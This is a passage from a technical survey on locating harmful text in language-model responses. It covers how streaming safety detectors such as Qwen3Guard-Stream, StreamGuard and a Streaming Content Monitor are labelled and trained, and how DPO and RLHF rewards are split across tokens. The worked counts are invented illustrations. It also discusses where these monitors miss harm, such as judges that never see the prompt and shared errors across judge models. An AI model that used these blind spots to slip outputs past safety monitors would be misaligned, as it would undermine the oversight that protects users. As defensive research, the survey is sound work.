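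### Replacing the labelers with rollouts

Math-Shepherd, a method published later in 2023, labels a step by sampling several continuations from that point and counting how many reach the known answer. Suppose four tickets cost $12 each, a voucher takes $10 off the total, and two people split the bill. Each should pay $19. A model writes three steps and makes a slip in the second, and eight rollouts from the end of each step give these (invented) counts:

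| Step | Rollouts that reach $19 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 48 − 10 = 28 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Here the hard label wrongly marks the second step as correct, because one rollout corrected the error. The soft label correctly drops at that step, but it measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, so a correct step toward a very hard problem would also get a low soft label.

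Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.15, so a drop from 0.875 to 0.75 between two steps could easily be noise.

### What changes when the label is harm

Harm has no answer key like the ones used to check rollouts in mathematics, so a second model has to judge how each rollout ended, and its mistakes enter the labels. More rollouts reduce the sampling noise but not these mistakes. If the judge tends to mistake chemical vocabulary for harm, it may flag all sixteen continuations of the encyclopedia sentence in the six-sentence example, and the label will look very certain.

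The idea of a first error also transfers badly to harmful responses. A wrong step in a proof usually invalidates the steps after it, so labelers lose little by stopping there. Labels that stop at the first harmful sentence are enough for a streaming detector, but an editor needs labels on the later sentences too, to remove the harmful ones and keep the harmless ones.

The most serious difficulty with sampled continuations is that harmful text often follows harmless text. When a model responds to a dangerous request with a warm opening, most continuations sampled from that opening may end in harm. Sampled continuations therefore tend to locate the model's earlier choice to comply rather than the place where the harmful text begins.

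But in one respect rollouts are more useful for harm than for mathematics, because later text can't undo a dangerous instruction. If the judge is accurate, a single harmless continuation proves that the text so far is harmless. The hard label relies on the same reasoning, which failed in the ticket example only because the error could be repaired. However, even if every sampled continuation is harmful, the text so far may be harmless. If 90% of the continuations from a greeting are harmful, sixteen rollouts will all be harmful about 19% of the time, and the greeting will look like where the harm begins.

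### Qwen3Guard-Stream: labeling the onset

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, adapted rollout labeling to harm for Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alibaba's open streaming detector. They credit the idea to a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on process reward models in mathematics. Their starting point is a response that already has a label of "unsafe" or "controversial", where controversial means that the verdict depends on context or policy. The procedure then turns this one label into a label for every token:

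1. For each token, several language models continue the response from that point.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a sister model that judges finished responses, classifies each completed version. The prefix becomes suspect if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human labels.
3. A large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges each suspect prefix as it stands, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
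4. The first token that fails both tests becomes the boundary.
5. The boundary token and all later tokens get the response's original label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

For the six-sentence example, sixteen rollouts from the end of each sentence might give the following result. The counts are again invented. Reaching 85% takes at least fourteen of the sixteen rollouts.

| Prefix ends with | Harmful rollouts | Share | Suspect? | Judge's verdict on the prefix | Final label |
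|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 14 of 16 | 0.88 | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Background | 15 of 16 | 0.94 | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Warning | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | No | Not needed | Safe |
| Dangerous instruction | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Tip about airing the room | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | Yes | Not needed | Unsafe |
| Closing offer | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | Yes | Not needed | Unsafe |

Models may write harmful text whichever token they continue from, so rollouts alone would have put the boundary at the greeting. Zhao and colleagues added the judge to avoid this.

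The example also shows how little the rollouts contribute to the final position. Once a dangerous instruction has appeared, nearly every completed version contains it and fails the first test. Before that point, the judge makes the final decision. The rollouts therefore change the boundary mainly when the judge would have flagged a harmless prefix, and even then only if fewer than 85% of the continuations turn out harmful. They take more compute than the judge but serve as a check on it, so a developer with a reliable judge might do nearly as well without them. SingStreamBench, for example, finds its onsets with a judge alone.

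In Zhao and colleagues' formula, the judge's only input is the response up to that token. If the judge really never sees the prompt, it would pass an answer about "food flavorings" that are in fact reagents, and the boundary would come too late or not at all. The rollout test can't fix this, because a token has to fail both tests.

Zhao and colleagues gave up on measuring accuracy against human token labels because annotators agreed too little. Instead, they asked people to mark the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence, and discarded the responses on which people were inconsistent. That left 813 ordinary responses, presumably the easier ones. In nearly 86% of them, the first token the detector flagged fell inside the marked sentence.

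The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged the first word of every response would have scored about 91%. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reused these 813 responses and found that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. The test mostly measures whether a detector flags a bad response immediately, and it contains few long harmless passages that a detector could flag too early.

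Reasoning models are a harder test because they write a long, informal train of thought before the answer. On 569 such transcripts, the detector caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the loose structure of the reasoning. The reasoning may also include a long discussion of a dangerous request before any decision on whether to help, which makes it hard to define where the unsafe content starts.

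Streaming also reduces accuracy on whole responses. The detector's average F1 is around two points below that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which processes the full response before classifying it. The detector classifies a response as unsafe only after flagging two tokens in a row, to avoid reacting to a single stray score.

*SentGuard* (2026) describes another detector, which doesn't use token labels. In its dataset, conversations are cut at sentence ends, and each prefix has its own safety label with supporting evidence. The detector first learns to judge complete responses and then prefixes. In use, it checks one sentence while the language model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. A detector of this kind can therefore wait for the end of a dangerous sentence without exposing the user to it.

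### StreamGuard: labeling the forecast

Kavumba and colleagues treat the forecast as the thing to learn, where Qwen3Guard-Stream tries to correct for it. Their detector, StreamGuard, has as its target the average harm of the continuations:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t},\; \tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>≤t</sub> is the response up to token *t*, *ỹ*<sup>(m)</sup> is the *m*-th rollout, and *O* is a judge's harm score between 0 and 1 for the completed response. The main setup uses *M* = 16 rollouts, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, and a Qwen3Guard model as the judge. At the last token, the target is the response's own label.

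If the judge answers only 0 or 1, the targets for the six-sentence example are the shares in the table above. The target is 0.88 for the greeting and 0.94 for the background. At the default threshold of 0.5, a detector that learned these targets perfectly would stop the response during the greeting. Kavumba and colleagues consider this an advantage because the detector can act before any harm appears.

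They also present rollouts as a way to avoid the false labels that broadcasting produces. Rollouts improve on broadcasting, but both methods train a detector to forecast whether the whole response will be harmful. Rollouts estimate this from sixteen continuations of the same text, so each label is much less noisy. The continuations also reflect what the four models would plausibly write, instead of the mix of responses that happens to be in the dataset.

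The chemistry student may still avoid this problem. Kavumba and colleagues ran rollouts only for unsafe prompts, so a greeting after the student's question presumably keeps its harmless label, and the detector can learn to treat it differently from a greeting after an unsafe prompt. The problem instead affects users whose dangerous-sounding requests would have received a harmless answer after a warm opening.

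The larger StreamGuard did somewhat better than the Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size on the same 813 unsafe responses. The first two rows below compare them, and the other rows show StreamGuard with different ways of combining its rollouts or different models writing them. "On time" means the detector fired by the end of the marked sentence. False alarms are counted on harmless responses from XSTest whose wording resembles that of unsafe requests.

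| Detector (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, mean of rollouts | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| StreamGuard, rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
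| StreamGuard, rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

An alarm counts as "on time" however early it comes, so a detector that flagged the first word of every response would score 100%. The measure therefore favors forecasting harm over finding where it starts. The false-alarm column is a better guide to the drawback of early alarms, and it shows no consistent difference between the two approaches. StreamGuard's smallest model raised fewer false alarms than its Qwen3Guard counterpart (6.3% against 7.1%), while the middle one raised more (6.0% against 4.9%).

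But those harmless responses mainly test whether a detector flags a response just because it contains alarming words. A forecast is more likely to fail on responses that start like harmful ones and then turn safe, and SingStreamBench would be a better test of that. The two detectors also differ in their base models and training data. Kavumba and colleagues didn't train the same model on boundary labels, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from forecasting.

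The minimum is the most interesting rule in the table for localization because it labels the onset. It gives a prefix a high target only if even the safest continuation is harmful, which is the one-sided proof described earlier. As expected, it produced later stops and the fewest false alarms. But its false alarm rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower than the mean's, about the size of the variation between training runs, and the detector missed more harmful responses. These results suggest that aiming for the onset loses a good deal of coverage for little reduction in false alarms, though the test had too few late onsets to show the benefit well.

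The last two rows confirm that a forecast depends on which model writes the continuations. Llama's rollouts led to earlier stops than Qwen's, presumably because Llama went along with harmful openings more often. A developer forecasting a particular model's behavior should probably sample from that model.

### The Streaming Content Monitor: judge labels plus a response label

The Streaming Content Monitor from Li and colleagues uses no rollouts. It learns from FineHarm, whose word labels come from a language model's verdict on each sentence, and it combines them with the label on the whole response. The loss has three parts:

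$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{response}} + \beta L_{\text{tie}}, \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\big(1 - c + c \max_i c_i\big)$$

The monitor gives each token a score *c*<sub>i</sub> and, during training only, uses the last token to compute a score *c* for the whole response. The first two parts of the training loss compare these scores with their labels. The third part penalizes a high response score when no token has a high score, because a harmful response must contain a harmful token. For example, when *c* is 0.9, this penalty is 1.27 if the highest token score is 0.2, but only 0.09 if the highest token score is 0.9.

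Li and colleagues also want the converse, that a harmless response contains no harmful tokens, but the formula doesn't enforce it. When the response score *c* is 0.1 and a token scores 0.9, the tying loss is only 0.01. Its gradient can raise the highest token score or lower the response score, but it never lowers a token score. The tying loss is therefore likely to catch more harm but also raise more false alarms.

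In use, the monitor stops a response once it has flagged *k* tokens, with *k* = 4 in the main results. The baseline is a classifier trained on whole responses and then run on every prefix as if it were complete. Each cell below gives the share of harmless responses passed, followed by the share of harmful responses caught:

| Parameters | Whole-response classifier on prefixes | Monitor | Monitor without the tying loss |
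|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.6% / 90.6% | 96.1% / 95.2% | 98.9% / 89.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.2% / 98.7% | 97.9% / 98.0% | 93.5% / 91.5% |
| 7 billion | 63.2% / 98.4% | 97.7% / 97.2% | 99.3% / 92.4% |

At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, the whole-response classifier blocked more than a third of the harmless responses, while the monitor blocked 2.3%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of token labels. The same classifier passed 93.3% of harmless responses when given the complete text, so most of its wrong blocks came from using it on unfinished text, which it had never seen in training. Li and colleagues also gave it the strictest settings in their search, a score of 0.9 on ten tokens, and a wider search might have found better ones. Still, the monitor did clearly better at all three sizes.

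The ablation of the tying loss mostly matches what the formula predicts. The tying loss helped the monitor catch more harmful responses and improved overall F1 at all three model sizes. For a developer whose main concern is false alarms, it made the monitor worse at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, where more harmless responses were blocked, and better at 1.5 billion. Some of these changes may come from where the threshold is set, since lowering *k* would also catch more harm and block more harmless text.

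Removing the response-level part altogether had a similar but larger effect. The monitor then passed 98.8% to 99.9% of harmless responses but caught only 81.4% to 86.5% of harmful ones. In this system, the label on the whole response mainly helps catch harm, and the token labels reduce false alarms.

Li and colleagues also tried the opposite, setting α to zero so that the token labels no longer counted. They report frequent false alarms and attribute them to relying on response-level information. The formula suggests a simpler cause, since with α at zero only the tying loss trains the token scorer directly, and it can only raise scores. Ordinary maximum pooling would also lower the highest token score in each harmless response, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well response-level labels could have worked.

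The monitor stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. It probably stops most of them shortly after the harm begins, rather than anticipating it. In a harmful response of average length, the 18% point falls in the fourth sentence, while the harm in FineHarm probably tends to begin around the second.

The monitors perform worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the largest monitor passed 96.1% of harmless texts but caught only 42.8% of harmful ones. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, it caught 69.2% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless ones. The 2.3% false-alarm rate on FineHarm therefore does not predict the rate on other text. The monitor still had higher overall scores than two older toxicity classifiers.

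### What the labels cost and where they go wrong

A harmful response of 21 sentences, the average length in FineHarm, would take a person nearly half an hour to rate sentence by sentence at the pace of the physicians in *CQA-Eval*. A judge model can label all the sentences in one call. If it judges growing prefixes of the response instead, it needs up to 21 calls, or about five if the developer uses binary search to find the first harmful prefix. Binary search works as long as a harmful prefix stays harmful when more sentences are added. Sampling 16 continuations from the end of each sentence produces 336 in total, and a judge has to read them all.

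| Source of labels | Work for 21 sentences | What the labels locate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nearly half an hour | Whatever the instructions ask for | Disagreement about the exact place |
| Judge model, sentence by sentence | One call | Sentences that seem harmful | Marking sensitive background as harmful |
| Judge model, growing prefixes | 5 to 21 calls | The onset | Missing harm that depends on an unseen prompt |
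| Rollouts | 336 continuations and 336 judgments | The earlier choice | Marking harmless openings as harmful |

Rollouts from every token take far more compute. A response of 400 tokens would need 6,400 continuations, and if each brought the response to 400 tokens, the models would generate well over a million tokens to label it. Kavumba and colleagues found that most of these rollouts are unnecessary. When they labeled only about every eighth token, StreamGuard flagged 93.1% of the unsafe responses on time and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the harmless ones, practically the same as with their much denser labels. Labeling every eighth token would cut the 6,400 continuations to about 800.

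Reusing labels also spreads the work of producing them over several detectors. StreamGuard's targets are attached to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse them to train detectors built on other models. A detector based on Google's Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, missed 3.5% of the unsafe responses and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the harmless ones. At 0.3 billion parameters, the false alarm rate rose to 11.6%, so very small detectors may not be able to use such labels well.

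Combining sources helps only if their errors differ. The models that label Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data are all from the Qwen family, and StreamGuard takes its harm scores from a Qwen3Guard model. If these models all wrongly treat chemical background as dangerous, neither the second test nor any number of rollouts will reveal the error. People are slow and disagree about exact positions, but they are the only source in the table that can expose a mistake all the models share. So a small set of human labels on harmless responses with alarming vocabulary may be more useful than a large set on obviously harmful ones.

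Part labels also have to train a better monitor than broadcasting, which needs no extra labelling. Li and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on each kind of label in turn. With broadcast labels, it flagged 5.7% of harmless responses and missed 3.2% of harmful ones. With labels derived from a judge model, it flagged 2.1% and missed 2.0%. Broadcasting also had a better overall score than either of the two automatic methods they rejected, so using poor part labels can be worse than having none. The test favoured the judge's labels because the same judge had helped to choose the test responses, but even part of that improvement would justify one model call per response.

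## Token-level credit assignment: dividing one reward among many tokens

Credit assignment divides one reward for a finished response among its tokens, so that training can change some of them more than others. Unlike process supervision, it doesn't need people or models to judge partial responses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 such methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are at least partly for agents that use tools, and 4 are for groups of agents.

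### Credit and harm can fall on different sentences

A token's credit is the change in expected reward that comes from choosing it. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the prompt plus everything written before token *y*<sub>t</sub>, and *R* is the reward for the finished response, then

$$\text{credit}(y_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, y_t] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$$

In reinforcement learning, a token's advantage is the difference between two average rewards. The first averages over the ways the model might continue after that token. The second also averages over the tokens the model might have chosen instead. The same definition works for sentences.

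Suppose a harmless response earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. The table below reuses the invented rollout counts from the Qwen3Guard-Stream example. We also assume that 70% of the model's responses to this prompt are harmless, so the expected reward starts at 0.70.

| Sentence | Expected reward afterwards | Credit | Harmful on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.12 | −0.58 | No |
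| Background | 0.06 | −0.06 | No |
| Warning | 0.25 | +0.19 | No |
| Dangerous instruction | 0.00 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Tip about airing the room | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Closing offer | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |

The greeting has more than twice as much negative credit as the dangerous instruction, although it contains no harm. The warning has positive credit because the model sometimes stops there. If the model had written "Here are the steps" just before the instruction, the instruction's credit would be close to zero, because the model would almost certainly have written the instruction next. Credit therefore corresponds to the earlier choice, one of the four possible meanings of "the harmful part".

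Credit also depends on what the token or sentence is compared with. In Zhang's more general definition, a developer replaces it with a stated alternative and compares the expected rewards from the same starting point. The dangerous instruction has strongly negative credit compared with a refusal, but none compared with another equally dangerous instruction. For a single response, a developer can estimate credit by sampling continuations of the same text. For an agent that uses tools, the text may omit something that affects the outcome, such as the state of a web page. Zhang proves that the text, actions and rewards can then be consistent with either positive or negative credit for the same action.

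Many developers give every token in a response the same credit instead of estimating credit token by token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the result. If two of eight responses are harmful, every token in those two gets about −1.7, including those in the background sentence.

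Broadcasting a reward to every token does less damage than broadcasting a response's label to every token when training a detector. In plain policy-gradient training, multiplying each token's gradient by the whole reward gives the same average update as multiplying it by the token's own credit, because the rest of the response's contribution to the reward averages out over the tokens the model might have chosen at that point. Broadcasting the reward therefore adds noise but no bias, and dividing the reward well reduces that noise.

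The argument holds only if the model samples its own responses during training. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so a harmless sentence that appears mainly in rejected responses can keep losing probability. The case for dividing the reward is therefore stronger for DPO than for GRPO.

### The token rewards implicit in DPO

DPO already contains a division of the reward, even though its training data compare only whole responses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, derive it by treating each token as one step in a sequence of decisions. For a policy π\* that fits the preferences perfectly, their result rearranges to

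$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the token's own reward, and *V*(*s*) is the expected future reward from *s* under the policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the left-hand sides are summed over a response, all the *V* terms cancel except the prompt's, which is the same for both responses in a pair. The log-ratios therefore rank the two responses correctly, and Yang and colleagues use each token's log-ratio as its reward.

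The formula also shows that these token rewards measure credit, apart from the penalty term. A safety label gives a reward only at the end, so *r*<sub>t</sub> is zero for every earlier token, and the log-ratio is the change in the forecast. Even a perfectly trained DPO model would therefore give a large negative token reward to the compliant greeting. Training on safety data doesn't make the log-ratios usable as harm scores.

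Real training doesn't fit the preferences perfectly, and the token rewards are noisy. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large with DPO to write positive film reviews. The log-ratios were high for some sentiment words, such as "pretty" and "weak", but also for scattered words with no obvious connection to sentiment.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which can make this worse. LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices, so the new model stays close to the reference. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that the log-ratios then become very small. After rescaling, they may give every token nearly the same weight, or put almost all the weight on a few arbitrary tokens. The supporting experiment is small, with one 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Still, a developer who uses LoRA and finds no benefit from token weights should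 check for either of these problems before abandoning the method.

### Dividing a reward model's score

If a developer has a separate reward model, its score can also be divided directly. RED, a reward redistribution method from 2024, runs the reward model on each prefix of the response and gives each token the change that it causes:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

These changes add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the empty one. The largest drop comes where the harm begins if the reward model scores unfinished text only on what it already contains, but probably at the greeting if the score reflects a prediction of how the response will end.

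A reward model trained only on finished responses may do neither reliably. Zhang (2025) argues in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that partial text lies outside such a model's training data, so its scores for that text can be wrong. Li and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they ran whole-response classifiers on prefixes.

Zhang's alternative, SCAR, uses Shapley values to divide the score of a complete response among its tokens or phrases. For *n* parts, the share of part *i* is

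$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all parts and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the parts in *S* are present. In other words, one adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when part *i* arrives. As with RED, the shares add up to the full score minus the score with nothing present.

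Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the parts. The six-sentence response has 64 subsets, but a 21-sentence response has about two million, so practical methods have to approximate. Many subsets also leave gaps in the text, so the objection to scoring partial text may still apply, although averaging over many subsets may reduce the errors.

### When neither sentence is harmful alone

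The cleaning guide, whose two products are dangerous only in combination, is a useful test for all these rules. Let *v* be 1 if the text is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then *v* is 1 with both sentences and 0 with only one or neither.

A deletion test therefore gives each sentence the full blame. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the sentences can be added. Whichever sentence is added second raises *v* from 0 to 1, and each is second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame.

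Maximum pooling, as before, can't represent the case if it scores each sentence in isolation.

A response that gives the same dangerous instruction twice makes a revealing comparison, because here either sentence is enough to cause the harm:

| Rule | Harmful only together | Same instruction twice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
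| Add sentences in reading order | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Maximum pooling, sentences in isolation | No solution | 1 and 1 |

The two cases have identical Shapley values but need different edits. Deleting one sentence fixes the cleaning guide but does not fix the repeated instruction. To choose the right edit, an editor would need the score of each subset, which the Shapley calculation produces and then averages.

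Reading order seems to be the best of these rules for training. A language model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones, so training can discourage mentioning the second product after the first without discouraging it elsewhere. Splitting the blame equally also discourages the sentence about the first product, which is good advice in most cleaning guides.

### Sentence shares before token shares

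Finer division isn't always better when the reward itself is unreliable. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that a reward model's errors do more damage when a method concentrates them on a few tokens. Their method divides the reward among sentences first:

1. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward and the sentence's internal representation change.
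2. From these changes, it estimates how strongly the reward depends on each sentence. A rule from bargaining theory turns the estimates into positive numbers *u*<sub>i</sub>, and discourages any of them from being close to zero.
3. Each sentence gets the share *u*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*u*<sub>j</sub> of the reward.
4. A small network divides the sentence's share among its tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1.

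Because every share is positive, every sentence's reward has the same sign as the total. If the six-sentence response gets a negative reward, the background, the greeting and the warning each get part of the penalty, even though the warning's credit in the earlier table was positive. In practice, Chen and colleagues apply the shares by raising or lowering each token's advantage within fixed limits. This is closer to broadcasting with limited adjustments than to locating harm, and they present it as a way to stabilize training.

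S2T-RLHF seems to succeed at that. In one run with a high learning rate, its training reward stayed positive, while the reward fell below zero for both SCAR and ABC, a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights. Each training step took 21 seconds with S2T-RLHF, compared with 27 for SCAR, 13 for ABC and 12 for training with a single shared reward.

Chen and colleagues also compared the trained models on prompts about toxicity and safety. For each prompt, a reward model chose the better of two responses. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won, then the percentage it lost:

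| Prompts | Against a single shared reward | Against ABC | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 48.4 / 45.4 | 46.9 / 48.9 | 51.6 / 44.4 |
| AdvBench | 52.5 / 43.4 | 52.5 / 41.4 | 44.4 / 49.6 |
| ToxiGen | 46.6 / 43.4 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 47.7 / 47.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 53.5 / 45.3 | 48.7 / 48.1 | 50.1 / 45.9 |

S2T-RLHF beat the shared reward on all four sets, but only by 3 to 9 percentage points. Its results against the other two methods were mixed. SCAR did better than S2T-RLHF on AdvBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers, so this comparison provides no evidence that a coarser division is safer.

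These numbers are also weak evidence about harm. The judge gives a general preference score and belongs to the same family as the reward model used in training. A win on AdvBench could mean that the model refused where the other complied, or that both refused and the winner did so more gracefully. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing a reward cannot correct a reward that is wrong. For example, if the reward model penalizes chemical vocabulary, S2T-RLHF will divide that penalty among the sentences.

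### Weighting tokens in preference losses

Several methods change DPO by giving each token a weight. Write ℓ<sub>t</sub> for a token's log-ratio, log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>). The weighted loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{chosen}} w_t \ell_t - \sum_{t \in \text{rejected}} w_t \ell_t\Big]\Big)$$

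Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1. If a method could set the weights for the background sentence in the rejected response to 0, training would no longer directly lower that sentence's probability.

Yang and colleagues' SePO was an early attempt to choose which tokens to train on. It trains a small model with DPO, calculates each token's log-ratio, and keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. The main model then trains on the average log-probability of the selected tokens, without a reference model. Because SePO selects tokens by DPO's implicit rewards, it would probably pick the compliant greeting in a safety pair as well as, or instead of, the dangerous instruction.

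In its own tests, SePO raised Llama 2 13B's score on a benchmark of difficult requests from 12.0% to 13.6%, while DPO lowered it to 10.6%. Both methods used HH-RLHF, an older set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The benchmark measures general helpfulness, so these results don't show whether the tokens SePO selected had anything to do with harm.

SparsePO, from Christopoulou and colleagues, learns the weights during training. Small networks compute a reward weight for each token from the reference model's internal activations, and this weight is often exactly zero. A second set of weights controls how far the model may move from the reference at each token. In the film-review experiment, about 80% of the reward weights were zero at first. That share later fell, to 20% in some runs, so the method spread the reward over more tokens.

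Newer results suggest that how SePO and SparsePO choose tokens doesn't matter very much. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave zero weight to the roughly 50 most frequent tokens, such as "the", commas and formatting marks. On Qwen2.5-7B, win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 49.7% for DPO, 50.6% for SePO, 51.1% for SparsePO and 52.8% for the frequency mask.

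Saini and colleagues also tested how well these frequent tokens predict human preferences. A reward model matched the human choice 67.8% of the time when given complete responses, but only 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when given just the frequent tokens. It matched 61.4% of the time with the frequent tokens removed, compared with 56.7% with the same number of random tokens removed. So part of the benefit of token weights may come from ignoring filler, which requires no knowledge of why a response was rejected. A frequency mask can't protect the chemistry background, because its words are rarer than the tokens the mask covers.

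### GAW-PO: sparing what the preferred responses need

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, ask a different question about each rejected token, namely whether penalizing it would also make good responses less likely. For each one they calculate a gradient *g*<sub>t</sub>, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that token more probable. They compare it with the corresponding direction for the chosen response in the same pair and with the average direction for all chosen responses. The comparison is an inner product, which is positive when two directions agree:

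$$a_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}} \rangle,\; \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}} \rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{a_t}{\max_j |a_j|}\right)$$

A rejected token gets a low weight if it agrees with either direction, while tokens in chosen responses keep a weight of 1. Since the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights of rejected tokens lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore never penalizes a rejected token more than DPO does, but every rejected token keeps at least a quarter of its penalty.

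In the published examples, weights tend to be highest where a rejected response first departs from what the user wanted. For a prompt that asked for data with no other text, the formatting mark that opened a forbidden code block got a high weight, and the mark that closed it got a lower one. Giving more weight to the choice that caused a problem than to its consequences again resembles credit assignment.

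GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, compared with 41.02 for DPO. Two of the three other token-weighting methods in the comparison scored below DPO. The gap of 0.97 between GAW-PO and DPO may be partly due to the learning rate, which was five times as high for GAW-PO.

A better test used the same learning rate for both methods and gradually reduced β, which lets the model move further from the reference. At the lowest β, the model trained with DPO lost almost all its ability, while the one trained with GAW-PO scored 47.82. Dutulescu and colleagues then replaced every weight with the average, 0.489, and the model still scored 45.73. With random weights, it scored 44.46. Most of the stability therefore came from penalizing rejected responses less overall. Choosing the right tokens added about two points, and more than half of that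 gain came from one coding benchmark.

If the chosen response in a safety pair is a refusal, GAW-PO's comparison within the pair probably won't protect a line of chemical background, because the refusal has little in common with it. The comparison with all chosen responses might protect the line, provided that many of them are helpful answers to questions like the student's. Multiple instance learning also needs such answers in its data. GAW-PO's effect on safety pairs remains a prediction, because the benchmarks didn't include harmful requests or over-refusal.

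### A separate division for each reward

All the methods so far divide a single reward, but developers often have one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, a paper from October 2026, divide each reward separately. For each one, their method runs the finished response through the model twice. Both runs include the information that the other rewards depend on, but only one includes the information for this reward, such as an error message or a rule in the prompt. The relevance *q*<sub>k,t</sub> of token *t* to reward *k* is the distance between the model's predictions at that token in the two runs. The token's advantage is then

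$$A_t = \sum_k A_k \Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}\Big]$$

where *A*<sub>k</sub> is the response's advantage on reward *k*, *q̄*<sub>k</sub> is the average relevance, and λ is the share of the advantage that follows relevance. (A final rescaling and a cap are left out here.)

Suppose the six-sentence response has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1.2 for safety. If the two are added into one shared total, every sentence gets −0.2. Now suppose λ is 0.8, the sentences are equally long, and the dangerous instruction is five times as relevant to the safety reward as each of the others. If helpfulness is spread evenly, the instruction gets −2.1 and every other sentence gets about +0.2, so training discourages the instruction while still encouraging the background sentences.

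That relevance would be hard to obtain. If the extra information is a rule against helping with dangerous substances, it probably changes the model's predictions most at the greeting, where a refusal would begin. An explanation of what is wrong with the fourth sentence might work better, but someone has to locate the harm before writing the explanation.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on database queries, instructions with several requirements, and tool calls. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.6% when each reward was spread evenly. On following instructions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 61.4% to 62.5%. A program can check these tasks against precise rules, which most judgments of harm lack.

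### Weighting DPO by harm scores

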